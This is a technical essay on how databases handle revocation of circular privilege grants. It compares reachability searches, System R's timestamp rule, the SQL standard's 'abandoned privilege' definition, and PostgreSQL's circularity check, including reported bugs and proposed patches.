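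Cramer and colleagues (2014) directly use chains of grants to define the right to pass on a privilege. A rooted delegation chain leads from the owner to a person through grants with the grant option. It may include the revoker, unlike the chains in their definition of independence. Like Bertino and colleagues, they require such a chain to the grantor of every grant on record, and call this the connectivity property. A grant that violates this property is orphaned.

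Their weak global delete restores the property through repeated rounds of deletion. One round is enough if users can pass a privilege on only when a chain of grants connects them to the owner. When the revoked grant is deleted, everyone left without a chain immediately loses that right, including all the members of a circle cut off from the owner, and deleting their grants can't break anyone else's chain.

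### Searching forward from the owner

A system can find the supported holders with an ordinary graph search:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Start a list of reached holders with only O on it.
3. Pick someone on the list whose grants the search has not yet examined. Add everyone to whom that person has granted the privilege with the grant option, unless they are already on the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the search has examined everyone on the list.
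5. Delete every grant made by someone who is not on the list.
6. Let anyone who is not on the list but still has a grant use the privilege without passing it on.

The search examines each holder at most once, so it can't go round a circle forever. The procedure looks at each grant at most twice, once while searching and once while deleting. With *n* holders and *m* grants, the running time is therefore proportional to *n* + *m*, written O(*n* + *m*). This assumes the system can look up grants by grantor, as System R could. Otherwise step 3 would have to scan the whole record for every person on the list.

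Suppose seven people hold a privilege, and the record contains nine grants. All carry the grant option except the last:

- O→R and O→B
- R→C
- C→D and D→C
- C→E and B→E
- D→F
- E→F, without the option

C and D form a circle. E has grants from both C and B, and B is independent of R. R now revokes its grant to C, and the search runs as follows:

| Person examined | Remaining grants with the option | Reached set afterwards |
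|---|---|---|
| (start) | | {O} |
| O | to R and B | {O, R, B} |
| R | none | {O, R, B} |
| B | to E | {O, R, B, E} |
| E | none | {O, R, B, E} |

C, D and F are not in the final set, so the system deletes C→D, D→C, C→E and D→F. C and D lose the privilege altogether. E keeps it because of B's grant. F can still use the privilege because of E's plain grant, but can no longer pass it on. Under the counting rule, the revocation would have stopped at C because C still had D's grant, and nobody would have lost anything.

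For a strong revocation, the system must determine who is independent of R. It can do this by running the same search while ignoring R.

Searching the whole graph is often unnecessary. The system can first collect C and everyone downstream of C, which in the example adds D, E and F. Nobody else can be affected, because any chain that used R's grant to C ends either at C or at someone downstream. Only E has a grant with the grant option from someone outside the group, so E is supported. A search forward from E finds nobody else who can pass the privilege on.

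This shortcut relies on the connectivity property because it assumes that B, being outside the affected group, has sound authority. If an earlier fault had left an orphaned grant on record, the shortcut might count that grant as support, but a full search from O would delete it.

### Separate points for using and granting

The grant diagrams taught to SQL students handle use-only holders without a separate step. Godfrey draws a point for each combination of user and privilege, and marks it to show what the user may do:

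- P means that the user has the privilege without the grant option.
- P* means that the user has it with the grant option.
- P** means that the user owns the object.

Arrows can start only at points marked P* or P**. After a revocation, the system deletes every point that has no path from a P** point. A user with both a P and a P* point can lose one and keep the other.

In the example with seven people, D's grant leads to F's P* point and E's grant leads to F's P point. After R revokes, one search determines both of F's rights. A path still runs from O through B and E to F's P point, so F keeps P. The only arrow to F's P* point comes from D, whose own point can no longer be reached from O, so F loses P*.

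The diagrams can also link different privileges. Someone who may update a whole table can grant the right to update a single column, which adds an arrow from the broader privilege to the narrower one. If the broader privilege is lost, the narrower one is lost too unless another path supports it.

### Abandoned privileges in the SQL standard

The SQL standard contains the same test, though in very different language. In the 1992 draft, X3H2's *Database Language SQL* (1992), the points of the graph are the grant records themselves, not the people. An arrow runs from one record to another if the second directly depends on the first. Broadly, this means that:

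- the first record carries the grant option;
- its recipient is the grantor of the second record, or it was a grant to all users;
- both records concern the same action on the same object.

The draft calls a record independent if no arrow leads to it. The owner's privileges on a table are independent because the database records them as coming from a special grantor called "_SYSTEM", which never received them from anyone.

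When someone revokes a grant, a dependent record P becomes abandoned if "there exists no path to P from any independent node", ignoring paths through the revoked record or through records that lose their grant option as a result of the command. With CASCADE, the system destroys all abandoned records, while with RESTRICT it allows the command only if no records would be abandoned.

A path of records from the owner's own record to A's grant to B corresponds to a chain of people from O to A, so the two tests agree. On the circular graph, the records A→B and B→A depend on each other, and A→B also depends on O→A. Once O revokes O→A, every path from the owner to the other two records runs through the revoked one, so both become abandoned. A self-grant fails for the same reason, since it depends on itself and so doesn't count as independent.

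Unlike a search from O, the standard's version works only if the recorded grants satisfied the connectivity property beforehand. If a fault has left an orphaned grant on record, and its grantor has no grant at all, no arrow leads to the orphaned grant. Taken literally, the definition makes that grant independent, so it can never become abandoned and can even support other grants.

A message in *Missing warning on revokes with grant options*, a thread on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list pgsql-hackers, considers whether the standard's rules guarantee this property. Its author reads the standard as letting people revoke any grant they made, even if they no longer have the grant option, whereas PostgreSQL's code requires the option. The author suggests that the rules on abandoned privileges may prevent any grant from outlasting its grantor's authority, in which case the difference would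 never matter.

Product manuals describe the test more loosely. Fujitsu's *Revoking privileges with the SQL statement REVOKE* calls a privilege abandoned if it still exists but its grantor no longer has the privilege, or if it derives from an abandoned privilege. On the circular graph, A and B still have the privilege from each other, so neither grant is abandoned by this definition. According to Mimer SQL's *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE*, when a user loses the "last instance" of a privilege with the grant option, the system recursively revokes the grants that the user made with it. The software may do more than these manuals describe, but a programmer who followed either wording would leave the circle in place.

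The descriptions of RESTRICT also differ. Suppose A and B have both granted C the privilege, and C has granted it to D. In Fujitsu's version of this case, A can revoke its grant to C with RESTRICT because B's grant still supports C's grant to D. Under Godfrey's rule, the command would fail because C has passed the privilege on, regardless of B's grant. Fujitsu's result fits the standard, since A's revocation leaves nothing abandoned.

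Circular grants also have a use under RESTRICT that the path test doesn't remove. *SQL Authorizationid*, a chapter from a book on SQL, suggests granting a privilege back to the person who gave it to you. If that person later tries to revoke your privilege and forgets to write CASCADE, the command fails because a grant now depends on yours. A grant to anyone else would have the same effect, and the grantor can still revoke your privilege by repeating the command with CASCADE.

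The standard also applies abandonment to other objects, such as views, which are stored queries that users can treat as tables. If a revocation would leave a view's owner unable to read a table the view uses, the view is abandoned and CASCADE deletes it. A table owner who revokes one person's right to read the table may therefore delete views that other people use.

### When a circle contains a denial

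So far, an extra record could only add holders. Some systems also let people record denials (the negative authorisations described earlier), so a new record can take access away.

In the 2014 paper by Cramer and colleagues, a denial from R to C suspends only R's own grant to C. This kind of denial is easy to accommodate because the search skips the suspended grant and otherwise works as before.

A denial that overrides other people's grants is harder to handle. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic*, examined such denials using a logic in which conclusions can depend on what other people have not said. They assume for simplicity that everyone with access can also pass it on. Their rules for access are:

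- The owner always has access.
- Anyone else has access if someone with access has granted it to them and nobody with access has denied it to them.

A denial therefore counts only if the person who made it has access. In a circle, that can depend on the denial itself.

Suppose O grants access to A, A grants it to B, and B denies it to A. If A has access, then B does too, so B's denial is valid and A can't have access. If A doesn't have access, then neither does B, so the denial is void and A does have access. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the rules can't consistently determine whether A has access.

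Cramer and colleagues discuss a case where the rules allow two answers. In the letters used here, O grants access to A and B, who deny it to each other, and both grant it to C. The rules require *a* = 1 − *b* and *b* = 1 − *a*, where 1 means having access and 0 means not having it. So either A has access and B doesn't, or the reverse, and nothing in the graph favours either answer.

There is no single smallest set here, because the two possible sets of holders are {O, A, C} and {O, B, C}, and neither contains the other. Their overlap, {O, C}, breaks the rules because C would have access without a grant from anyone who has it. The argument for a single smallest set relied on the fact that adding a supported holder never removed another.

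One might still give C access, since C has it in both solutions. Cramer and colleagues reject this because nobody could say whether C's authority came from A or from B. They prefer a method called the well-founded semantics, which accepts a conclusion only if it has a justification that doesn't run in a circle. For these rules, a system can carry it out with repeated searches from O:

1. Search while ignoring all denials. Anyone the search doesn't reach has no access, so their denials are void.
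2. Search again, applying every denial that might still be valid. Anyone the search reaches definitely has access.
3. Search again, applying only the denials made by people who definitely have access. Anyone the search doesn't reach has no access.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Anyone not settled by then is undecided.

When A and B deny each other, the first search reaches everyone, the second reaches only O, and the third reaches everyone again. A, B and C are all undecided. The system refuses access to undecided people until O resolves the conflict, for example by removing A's access or B's.

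Under the cautious result, C loses access because of a dispute between two other people, although C would have kept it whichever of them prevailed. In the earlier example, B can also shut out A, who gave B access, but B then loses access too. This strengthens Ambrossio's case for making the power to override other grantors a separate permission. Still, refusing access while O decides seems better than guessing, since a wrong guess could let someone read data despite a valid denial.

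The first search also stops people from making their denials count by granting themselves access. Suppose O grants access to A. B, who has no grant from anyone else, grants access to B and denies it to A. The search never reaches B, so B's denial is void and A keeps access. Cramer and colleagues show that another method, the Kripke-Kleene semantics, leaves both A and B undecided. Under that method, someone with no authority could block a legitimate user.

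A simpler remedy is to forbid any circle that contains a denial, as some of the same researchers did in an earlier paper. This avoids the contradictions, but the system may have to refuse an urgent denial because of grants that the person issuing the denial doesn't know about.

### Searching large graphs

Without denials, a single search is fast enough for most grant graphs. With 10,000 holders and 50,000 grants, it takes at most about 110,000 simple steps. The time adds up if a system repeats the search after each of many revocations, so researchers have long looked for methods that reuse results from earlier searches.

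They usually measure the total time needed to delete every arrow, one at a time, while keeping track of which points the source can still reach. *Decremental Strongly-Connected Components and Single-Source Reachability in Near-Linear Time* (2019) reduced this total to roughly *m*, and traces the earlier bounds back to work by Even and Shiloach in 1981. The last column below gives rough figures for the same graph, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

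| Method | Total time grows with | 10,000 holders, 50,000 grants |
|---|---|---|
| New search after every deletion | *m*(*n* + *m*) | 3 billion |
| Even and Shiloach, 1981 | *mn* | 500 million |
| Best general method before 2019 | *m*√*n* | 5 million |
| 2019 method | *m* | 50,000 |

Cui, Li and colleagues achieved almost the same total time for a harder problem in *Partially Dynamic Single-Source Shortest Paths in Almost-Linear Time* (October 2026). Their method keeps an estimate of the distance from the source to every point, and identifies exactly which points the source can't reach. The total time is *m*^(1+o(1)), where the exponent approaches 1 as the graph grows.

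Their method is also deterministic. The previous best method for distances was randomised, and its guarantee applied only if the deletions didn't depend on the method's earlier answers. That condition is doubtful for revocations, because people often decide what to revoke after checking who still has access.

These results don't fit an ordinary database well, because people keep making new grants between revocations. Cui and colleagues have one method for graphs that only lose arrows and another for graphs that only gain them, but neither handles both kinds of change. For mixed changes, the 2019 paper gives an update time of about |S|*m*/*t* and a query time of about *t*, where |S| is the number of sources and *t* lies between 1 and |S|. A grant graph has one source, the owner, so |S| and *t* both equal 1, and each update takes time of about *m*, which is no better than searching again from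 scratch.

Faster methods exist for planar graphs, which can be drawn without any arrows crossing. *Breaking Two Barriers for Dynamic Planar Reachability* (2026) builds on a method by Karczmarz that processes all the deletions in roughly *n* total time. But grant graphs need not be planar. For example, a graph in which five people have all granted a privilege to one another is not.

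## When the order of grants changes the result

System R handled circular grants by storing the time of every grant instead of searching the graph. Under its grant-order rule, a grant survived only if its grantor still held an authority received before making that grant.

### Comparing times instead of searching

In System R's permission records, each privilege has a number. Zero means that the recipient doesn't have the privilege from that grantor, and any other number is the time of the grant. The times can come from a clock or a counter, as long as they always increase and no two commands get the same one. To revoke a grant, the procedure that Griffiths and Wade published works like this:

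1. Delete the grant by setting its time to zero.
2. Among the recipient's remaining grants of the same privilege with the grant option, find the earliest. Call its time *m*. If there are none, let *m* be the current time.
3. Find every grant of the privilege that the recipient made before *m*, and revoke each one in the same way, starting from step 1.

Like the counting rule, this procedure examines only people who have just lost a grant, but it also checks when they received their other grants.

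The system runs the procedure separately for each privilege, so a single command can have mixed results. In an example adapted from Griffiths and Wade, three people give C overlapping privileges, all with the grant option, and C passes everything on to D before the last of them has acted:

| Time | Grant | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A→C | READ, INSERT |
| 20 | B→C | READ, DELETE |
| 25 | C→D | READ, INSERT, DELETE |
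| 30 | E→C | READ, DELETE |

At time 35, B revokes everything it granted to C. The system then compares the times of C's remaining grants with time 25, when C made the grant to D:

| Privilege | Times of C's remaining grants | Earliest | C's grant to D at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 15, 30 | 15 | Survives |
| INSERT | 15 | 15 | Survives |
| DELETE | 30 | 30 | Deleted |

C can still delete rows because of E's grant, but D no longer can. At time 25, C's right to delete rows came from B alone. C's right to read came from both A and B, and A's grant would have been enough by itself.

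### Why a circle cannot support itself

Griffiths and Wade also trace a revocation through a circle. Their example is the circular graph with one extra grant, from A to C. With times that fit their account, the grants are O→A at 5, A→B at 10, B→A at 15 and A→C at 20. When O revokes its grant to A, the procedure makes three passes:

| Pass | Person examined | Earliest remaining authority | Grant deleted |
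|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 15, from B | A→B |
| 2 | B | None | B→A |
| 3 | A | None | A→C |

On the first pass, A still has B's grant, so the counting rule would stop there. But B made that grant at time 15, too late to support the grant A made to B at time 10. Once A's grant to B is revoked, B has nothing to pass on, and the rest of the circle is revoked too. A's grant to C survives the first pass because A made it at time 20, after receiving B's grant. The procedure revokes it only on returning to A.

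The same thing happens to a circle of any length. If every grant on record had proper support before the revocation, then when the procedure stops, each remaining grant either comes from O or depends on an earlier grant that gave its grantor the authority to make it. Tracing this support back from any grant leads to earlier and earlier grants, and because the record is finite, the trace must end at a grant from O. A circle can't support itself, because each grant would have to be older than the next all the way round, which would make the first grant older than itself.

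The times also remove the ambiguity in the counting rule, under which A and B could consistently both have the privilege or both lack it. If each grant depends only on earlier grants, checking them from oldest to newest gives only one possible answer for each.

Bertino and colleagues compare timestamps in their definition of support, and remark that timestamps are necessary to prevent cycles. That is true of a rule that checks only neighbouring grants, but the reachability search removes cycles without using timestamps.

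The published procedure seems to miss the smallest circle, a self-grant. Suppose O grants the privilege to A at time 5, and A grants it to itself at time 8. When O revokes, A's earliest remaining authority is the self-grant, so *m* is 8. The procedure deletes only the grants that A made before time 8, so the self-grant survives and A keeps the privilege. Deleting grants made at or before *m* would fix this. The definition by Bertino and colleagues avoids the problem because it requires a supporting grant to have an earlier timestamp than the grant it supports.

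The rule also relies on correct timestamps. In the three-pass example, suppose someone had set the clock back, so that B's grant to A was stamped 8 instead of 15. A would then appear to have had authority from B before granting to B at time 10, so O's revocation would delete no other grants and the circle would survive. Stamping grants from a counter that only goes up, instead of a clock, prevents this.

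### The same arrows with different results

Anyone who keeps a privilege under the grant-order rule has a chain of grants from O, so the rule never keeps anyone whom reachability would remove. But it sometimes removes people whom reachability would keep. None of the four test graphs shows this, because both rules give the same result on all of them. The following grants do:

- At time 5, O grants the privilege to B.
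- At time 10, O grants it to A.
- At time 20, A grants it to C.
- At time 30, B grants it to A.

At time 40, O revokes its grant to A. The chain O→B→A→C remains, so under a reachability test A and C both keep the privilege. Under a test that also considers grant order, A keeps the privilege through B's grant, but C loses it because B's grant to A was made at time 30 and can't support A's grant to C at time 20.

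If B had acted sooner, the arrows would be the same but C would be safe:

| Rule | B grants to A at time 30 | B grants to A at time 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A and C keep the privilege | A and C keep the privilege |
| Grant order | A keeps it, C loses it | A and C keep the privilege |

The effect can spread down a chain of grants. In an example from Bertino and colleagues, the owner, O, grants the privilege to B and C. B grants it to D at time 40, D grants it to E at 50, C grants it to D at 60, and D grants it to F at 70. E then grants it to G at 80. When B revokes its grant to D, F keeps the privilege but E and G lose it. G loses it even though E's grant to G came after C's grant to D, because E's authority rested on a grant that D made before receiving the privilege from C.

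Lecture notes from Purdue University use the same pattern of grants to compare this result with a revocation that ignores the times. When the times are ignored, E and G keep the privilege too. That variant is the counting rule, which gives the same answer as reachability here because the graph has no circles.

### Should a later grant rescue an earlier one?

The argument for deleting C's grant is that A's only authority at time 20 came from O, who has since withdrawn it. B's later grant allowed A to choose readers from time 30 onwards, but B didn't approve the choices A had already made and may never have heard of C. If B's grant can support those earlier choices, B is vouching for everything A did before B was involved.

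Bertino and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their non-cascading revocation, in which the revoker takes over as grantor. In their example, if C revokes D's privilege this way, C becomes a grantor to F but not to E. D made the grant to E before receiving anything from C, so that grant did not depend on C's.

The "as if never made" definition also requires deleting the grant. Without O's grant to A, A's command at time 20 would have failed, and nothing B did at time 30 would have made it succeed.

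However, A is still entitled to authorise C. A decided that C should have access, has not changed that decision, and could repeat the grant immediately after the revocation. The deletion therefore only interrupts C's work until A notices and grants access again. The rule gives O almost no protection against a dishonest A, and C could lose access for a week just because an honest A is away.

Repeating A's grant may not repair all the damage. If C had granted the privilege to others, those grants are also gone, and C has to make them again. System R also drops a view if its owner has no remaining grant on the underlying table that predates the view, even if a later grant would let the owner define the same view again immediately.

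The order of the grants may just reflect careful planning. Suppose O wants B to take over responsibility for A. Sensibly, B grants A the privilege before O revokes, so that A never loses access. Under grant order, O's revocation then deletes every grant A made before B's grant. If O revokes first, A has no authority for a while, and those earlier grants are deleted under either rule. So under grant order, neither sequence preserves A's earlier grants.

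Reachability seems the better default because a grant in a database is usually a standing permission, so C's access today should depend on whether A still wants C to have it and still has the authority to give it. The grant-order rule makes more sense where grantors must have had authority when they made each grant. An auditor may not accept authority that A received at time 30 as justification for a grant A made at time 20. A system could satisfy both concerns by asking A to confirm the grant and recording the time of the confirmation, though C's access would be uncertain until A replied.

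### A stricter comparison in Db2

The order of grants still matters in Db2, a commercial database. According to IBM's *REVOKE statement*, a page in the manual for Db2's mainframe version, revoking a privilege from a user can also remove the grants that user made, unless someone else had granted the user the privilege before the revoker did. Db2 therefore checks whether C had another grant before receiving the revoker's, whereas System R checks whether C had one before passing the privilege on.

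System R and the rule in the manual give different results in the example that led Griffiths and Wade to propose labelled grants. In that example, C receives the privilege from A, then from B, and then grants it to D. When A revokes its grant to C, System R lets D keep the privilege. Under the manual's rule, D loses it because nobody had granted C the privilege before A did.

Db2 thus gives A the control over D's access that A may have expected, but only because A was C's first grantor. If B had granted first, A's revocation would not affect D's access. The rule is also harder to justify than System R's, because C already had valid authority from B when granting the privilege to D and could have made that grant without A.

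Db2 also offers a way to keep C's grant in the handover from O to B. If the system is configured to allow it, the revoker can add the clause NOT INCLUDING DEPENDENT PRIVILEGES, which leaves the recipient's onward grants in place under the recipient's name. This suits the handover because A still has authority from B. If A had no other authority, the clause would leave C's grant orphaned.

A later revocation can still remove such a grant. In IBM's example, a user grants a privilege to someone else, loses it by a revocation of this kind, and later receives it again. If someone then revokes the user's privilege with dependent privileges included, the old grant is revoked too, although the user made it before receiving the authority that has just ended. System R, by contrast, never connects an authority with grants that its holder made before receiving it.

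### Repeated and useless grants

In the example where C loses the privilege, A might try to protect C by repeating the grant at time 35, after B's grant has arrived. This doesn't work in System R as Griffiths and Wade describe it, because the system keeps only the earlier time when the same person makes the same grant twice. If it kept only the later time, C would appear to have made some onward grants before receiving the privilege, and a revocation could wrongly delete them.

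But when O revokes at time 40, the system deletes A's grant from time 20 and has no record of the one from time 35, so C loses access. C should have kept access under the "as if never made" definition, because A could have made the second grant on B's authority alone.

In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that the original design kept too few duplicate grants, so it could deny someone a privilege it should have allowed. His corrected version allows several grants from one person to another, each with its own timestamp.

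Keeping the repeats makes the record longer, and some of the grants in it can never affect who has access. A grant back to O is one example, since O's authority needs no support. A system can safely keep such grants because they don't give anyone access they shouldn't have.

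## Refusing circular grants when they are made

A database can also deal with circular grants by refusing to record them. Without circles, counting the remaining grantors always gives the right answer, and revocation needs neither timestamps nor a search from the owner. PostgreSQL takes this approach. Lane introduced the count in 2004, along with a check on new grants.

### Lane's check

Suppose B wants to grant a privilege to A, with the grant option. Lane had PostgreSQL do the following before recording the grant:

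1. Make a temporary copy of the grants on the object.
2. In the copy, delete every grant that gives A the grant option, and everything that depends on those grants.
3. Look up B in the copy. If B still has the grant option, accept the new grant, and otherwise refuse it.

In the circular graph, the last grant is B's grant back to A. Step 2 deletes O's grant to A, which leaves A with nothing to pass on, so A's grant to B is deleted too. B then has no grants left in the copy, so PostgreSQL refuses B's grant to A with the message "grant options cannot be granted back to your own grantor". A self-grant fails more directly, because step 2 deletes the grantor's own grant options.

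The check tests whether the grantor's authority depends on the recipient. A grant from B to A passes if B is independent of A, in the same sense that strong revocation requires a grantor to be independent of the revoker.

According to its source code, PostgreSQL runs the check only on grants that carry the grant option, because a grant without it can't support any other grant. It also skips the check if the grantor is the owner, who needs no authority from anyone.

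When the check works as intended, refusing a circular grant takes nothing away from the recipient at the time. If B's only authority comes from A, then A already has the privilege. B's grant could matter only after A had lost every other source of the privilege, and by then B would have nothing to pass on. If O later grants the privilege to B directly, B's grant to A becomes acceptable, but PostgreSQL keeps no record of the refused grant, so B has to issue it again.

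### Acceptable grants that later form a closed circle

Lane reasoned that if the grantor passes the check, the grantor didn't get the rights from the recipient, and so "the grant is not circular". But a grantor can have one source of authority that depends on the recipient and another that doesn't. Suppose O grants the privilege to both A and B, who then grant it to each other:

| New grant | Grants deleted from the copy | What the grantor still has | Result |
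|---|---|---|---|
| O→A | No check | O is the owner | Accepted |
| O→B | No check | O is the owner | Accepted |
| A→B | O→B | O→A | Accepted |
| B→A | O→A, then A→B | O→B | Accepted |

Each grant is reasonable when made, because each grantor has a separate source. Together, though, the last two form a circle.

The circle does no harm until O has revoked both of its own grants. Under the count, A and B then each keep the privilege because of the other's grant, even though no chain of grants leads from O to either of them.

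PostgreSQL's code leads to this result. In the version of 23 November 2026, PostgreSQL still checks new grants by Lane's method, and a cascading revocation still stops if the person has the grant option from anyone else. Neither function looks for a chain from the owner. The developer Jacob Champion wrote in July 2026, in the discussion *REVOKE's CASCADE protection doesn't work with INHERITed table owners*, that he was not sure the check was "correctly preventing cycles". He gave no example, but this one justifies his doubt.

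This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. Two managers might each have a grant from O and grant the privilege to each other as cover for holidays. If both leave, O could revoke both grants and reasonably believe that neither still has access.

A single revocation is enough to leave A and B with only each other's grants if they share a source. Suppose O grants the privilege to M, M grants it to A and B, and A and B then grant it to each other. All the grants pass the check because A and B each have a separate grant from M. When O revokes M's privilege, the system deletes M's grants to A and B, but their grants to each other remain.

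M can escape revocation too, because step 2 of the check relies on counting. Suppose B grants the privilege back to M before O revokes. All of B's authority comes from M, so the check should refuse the grant. In the copy, the system deletes O's grant to M and then M's grants to A and B. A and B still have grants from each other, so it deletes nothing more. B appears to have the grant option independently of M, and the system accepts the grant. M then keeps the privilege when O revokes. So once the record contains one circle, the check can accept the kind of grant that Lane wrote it to refuse.

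For the first eight years, an unrelated fault in PostgreSQL kept circular grants from surviving revocation. Cascading revocations deleted a person's onward grants even when that person had another source, which broke up circles along with legitimate grants. Lane corrected the fault in August 2012, which made the count work as intended but also allowed circles to survive.

### Should a database forbid every circle?

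A stricter check would refuse B's grant to A whenever a chain of existing grants led from A to B, even if B also had authority from elsewhere. The record would then never contain a circle, and the count would always be correct.

PostgreSQL's developers seem to have wanted to prevent all circular grants. In 2022 Robert Haas was preparing a check for grants of role membership, and he wrote in a code comment that chains of grants should "remain acyclic" (free of circles) so that a cascading revocation could always remove everything that depended on a grant. Stephen Frost quoted the comment when he reviewed the change in *pg_auth_members.grantor is bunk* (2022). In the same comment, Haas described his check as similar to Lane's, which doesn't guarantee that chains remain acyclic.

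But forbidding every circle would also block some useful grants, such as those used in a handover from O to B. Suppose O has granted the privilege to both A and B, and B tries to grant it to A before O revokes its own grant to A. If A once granted the privilege to B, the stricter check refuses B's grant until A revokes that old grant, which B doesn't need. If B had granted first, the system would have accepted B's grant and refused A's, though the two grants are equally well supported.

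Lane's check has the advantage of allowing the handover. But it also lets some circles through, so it's safe only if the revocation procedure can detect a circle that has lost its outside support. A count isn't enough to detect this.

### Authority borrowed from a group

The failures that PostgreSQL users have reported come from another weakness, which involves membership in groups. PostgreSQL calls both users and groups roles, and a member of a group can usually use the group's privileges as well as their own. This gives two ways of working out whether someone has the grant option, and PostgreSQL has a function for each:

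- *aclmask* counts the person's own grants and those of any group whose privileges the person can use. If the group owns the object, it treats the member as the owner.
- *aclmask_direct* counts only grants made to that person by name, and treats only the actual owner as the owner.

Lane's check and the cascading revocation both use *aclmask*, but PostgreSQL uses *aclmask_direct* to choose which role to record as the grantor. It can therefore record a grant under a person's own name even though the grant passed the check only because of a group's authority. When the person leaves the group, they lose that authority, but the grant remains.

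Virender Singla reported an example on 1 October 2025, after an upgrade of PostgreSQL had failed. The steps in Singla (2025), *Revoke role membership does not remove cascade privileges*, are as follows, with O and A in place of the original names:

1. O creates a database and grants A all privileges on it, with the grant option.
2. A tries to grant the same privileges to itself, and PostgreSQL refuses.
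3. O makes A a member of O's own role.
4. A tries the self-grant again, and PostgreSQL accepts it.
5. O ends A's membership. The self-grant stays on record.

At step 4, the check correctly deletes O's grant to A from the copy. But A is now a member of the owner's role, so *aclmask* treats A as the owner, and A appears to have authority that doesn't depend on A. After step 5, A has lost that authority but kept the self-grant, which is the smallest circle and one the check was supposed to exclude. According to Singla, A can still grant the privileges to others even if O revokes A's right to do so.

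The self-grant also explains the failed upgrade. PostgreSQL can move a database to a new version by using a program called pg_dump to write out the commands that would recreate the database, then running them on the new system. The new system refuses one of these commands, A's self-grant, because A no longer belongs to O's role.

This can happen even if A doesn't join the owner's role. In the example that Reshke posted in August 2026, O grants a privilege to A and to a group, G, both with the grant option. A belongs to G and grants the privilege to itself. The check deletes O's grant to A from the copy, but still finds the grant option through G. Reshke found that the database could be restored while A remained in G, but not after A left.

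Champion's report of June 2026 concerned revocation and didn't require a circle of grant options. He set up two tables, one owned by his own superuser account and the other by a group called admins. A user called bob, who belonged to admins, received all privileges on both tables with the grant option and granted them to himself without it. Champion then tried to revoke bob's privileges on each table without using CASCADE:

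| Table | Is bob a member of the owning role? | Result of REVOKE |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Champion's account | No | PostgreSQL refuses, because bob's self-grant depends on the revoked grant |
| Owned by admins | Yes | PostgreSQL revokes the grant and leaves the self-grant |

PostgreSQL should have refused both times. On the second table, its check found that bob still had the grant option because it treated him as the owner. The self-grant is therefore orphaned. It adds nothing to bob's access while he belongs to admins, but if he leaves the group, it lets him keep using the table.

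The code suggests that the owner can clean this up after bob leaves by granting him the privilege again with the grant option, then revoking it with CASCADE. This time bob has no other source for the option, so the revocation deletes the self-grant too. The same method fails on Singla's example because that self-grant carries the grant option, and the code counts it as another source.

An administrator can remove Singla's self-grant by acting as A and revoking it. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November 2026, should make this easier. According to its release notes, REVOKE can now name the role on whose behalf it acts, in a GRANTED BY clause. PostgreSQL previously ignored that clause when a superuser used it, as David Johnston explained in *Revoke Connect Privilege from Database not working* (2025). But someone still has to notice the leftover grant, and an owner who isn't an administrator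 can't remove it this way.

### Three attempts at a fix

Reshke first proposed changing step 2 of the check so that it also deleted the grant options of every group whose privileges the recipient could use. In his example, this deletes G's grant as well as A's. A then has no authority in the copy, so PostgreSQL refuses the self-grant. He wasn't sure the change would be right in every case.

Andrey Borodin replied the same day with a case that Reshke's change would get wrong (Borodin 2026, *check_circularity does not prevent from creating circular grants*). The owner grants a privilege to a group, and the group grants it to one of its own members. This isn't circular, because the group got its authority from the owner and would keep it if the member left. But Reshke's change would delete the group's grant from the copy, since the recipient can use the group's privileges. The group would then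 seem to have no authority of its own, and PostgreSQL would refuse a valid grant.

Borodin suggested changing step 3 instead, so that it used *aclmask_direct* and ignored any authority the grantor had only through membership. Reshke adopted this in his second version. The two proposals give different results on these grants:

| Attempted grant | Present check | Reshke's first version | Step 3 counts only direct grants |
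|---|---|---|---|
| A to itself, while in a group that has the option | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| A to itself, while a member of the owner's role | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A group to one of its members | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

The middle row is Singla's case. Reshke's first version would not have fixed it, because step 3 would still have treated A as the owner.

Counting only direct grants still lets members use a group's authority properly. When a member without their own grant option grants a privilege through the group, PostgreSQL records the group as the grantor. It then checks the group's own authority, and the grant doesn't depend on the member staying in the group.

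Champion proposed the same substitution in the code for cascading revocations and wanted to add it to older versions of PostgreSQL too. With his change, revoking bob's privileges on the second table would fail without CASCADE, as it already does on the first.

Reshke tested the two patches and found that each fixed only its own author's case, so he concluded that PostgreSQL needed both. The code gives another reason to adopt them together. Suppose O grants a privilege to A and to group G, A belongs to G, and A grants the privilege to B. B then tries to grant it back to A. With Reshke's patch alone:

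1. The check deletes O's grant to A from the copy.
2. The cascading deletion still uses *aclmask*, which finds that A has the option through G. It therefore leaves A's grant to B in place.
3. B has a direct grant from A in the copy, so the check accepts B's grant to A.

If A later leaves G and O revokes its grant to A, A and B will hold the privilege only through their grants to each other. Champion's patch would prevent this by making step 2 ignore A's membership in G.

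As an alternative, Reshke mentioned making PostgreSQL refuse to remove someone from a group if that would leave a bad grant behind. He preferred refusing the self-grant when it is made, which seems right. Administrators often remove people from groups to take access away quickly, and a grant someone made to themselves would be a poor reason to block that. Membership also affects every object the group can use, so the system would have to check the grants on all of them.

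### Stricter checks and existing databases

Ayush Tiwari, who reviewed Champion's patch, objected to making the check on new grants stricter without other changes. Restoring a database means issuing its old grants again, and they go through the same check. A stricter check could therefore reject grants that PostgreSQL had accepted earlier (Tiwari, 2026).

Champion replied that these databases already failed to restore, and asked for an example of one that didn't. Tiwari described a database in which a member of the owner's role had made a self-grant and still belonged to that role. PostgreSQL can restore this database today because it restores the membership too, and the check accepts the self-grant again. With the stricter check, the restore would produce an error. Tiwari concluded that the stricter check should come with a change to how PostgreSQL dumps and restores grants.

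This is a good reason to delay the stricter check, but not to keep the present one indefinitely. A self-grant adds nothing as long as its maker has a proper grant from someone else, so pg_dump could leave it out without anyone losing access. Longer circles are harder to leave out, because pg_dump would have to work out which grants the owner's authority still supports.

Dropping or changing old grants without telling anyone could also cause trouble. PostgreSQL's developers discussed a related problem, role memberships whose recorded grantor no longer exists, in *Major Version Upgrade failure due to orphan roles entries in catalog* (2026). Lane offered to have the dump program write out such a membership without a grantor and print a warning. Haas didn't see why a warning was needed and feared it would make people think something was wrong, but Lane wanted one because the restored database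 would not match the original. For circular grants a warning seems worthwhile, since someone may have been relying on the grant to keep access.

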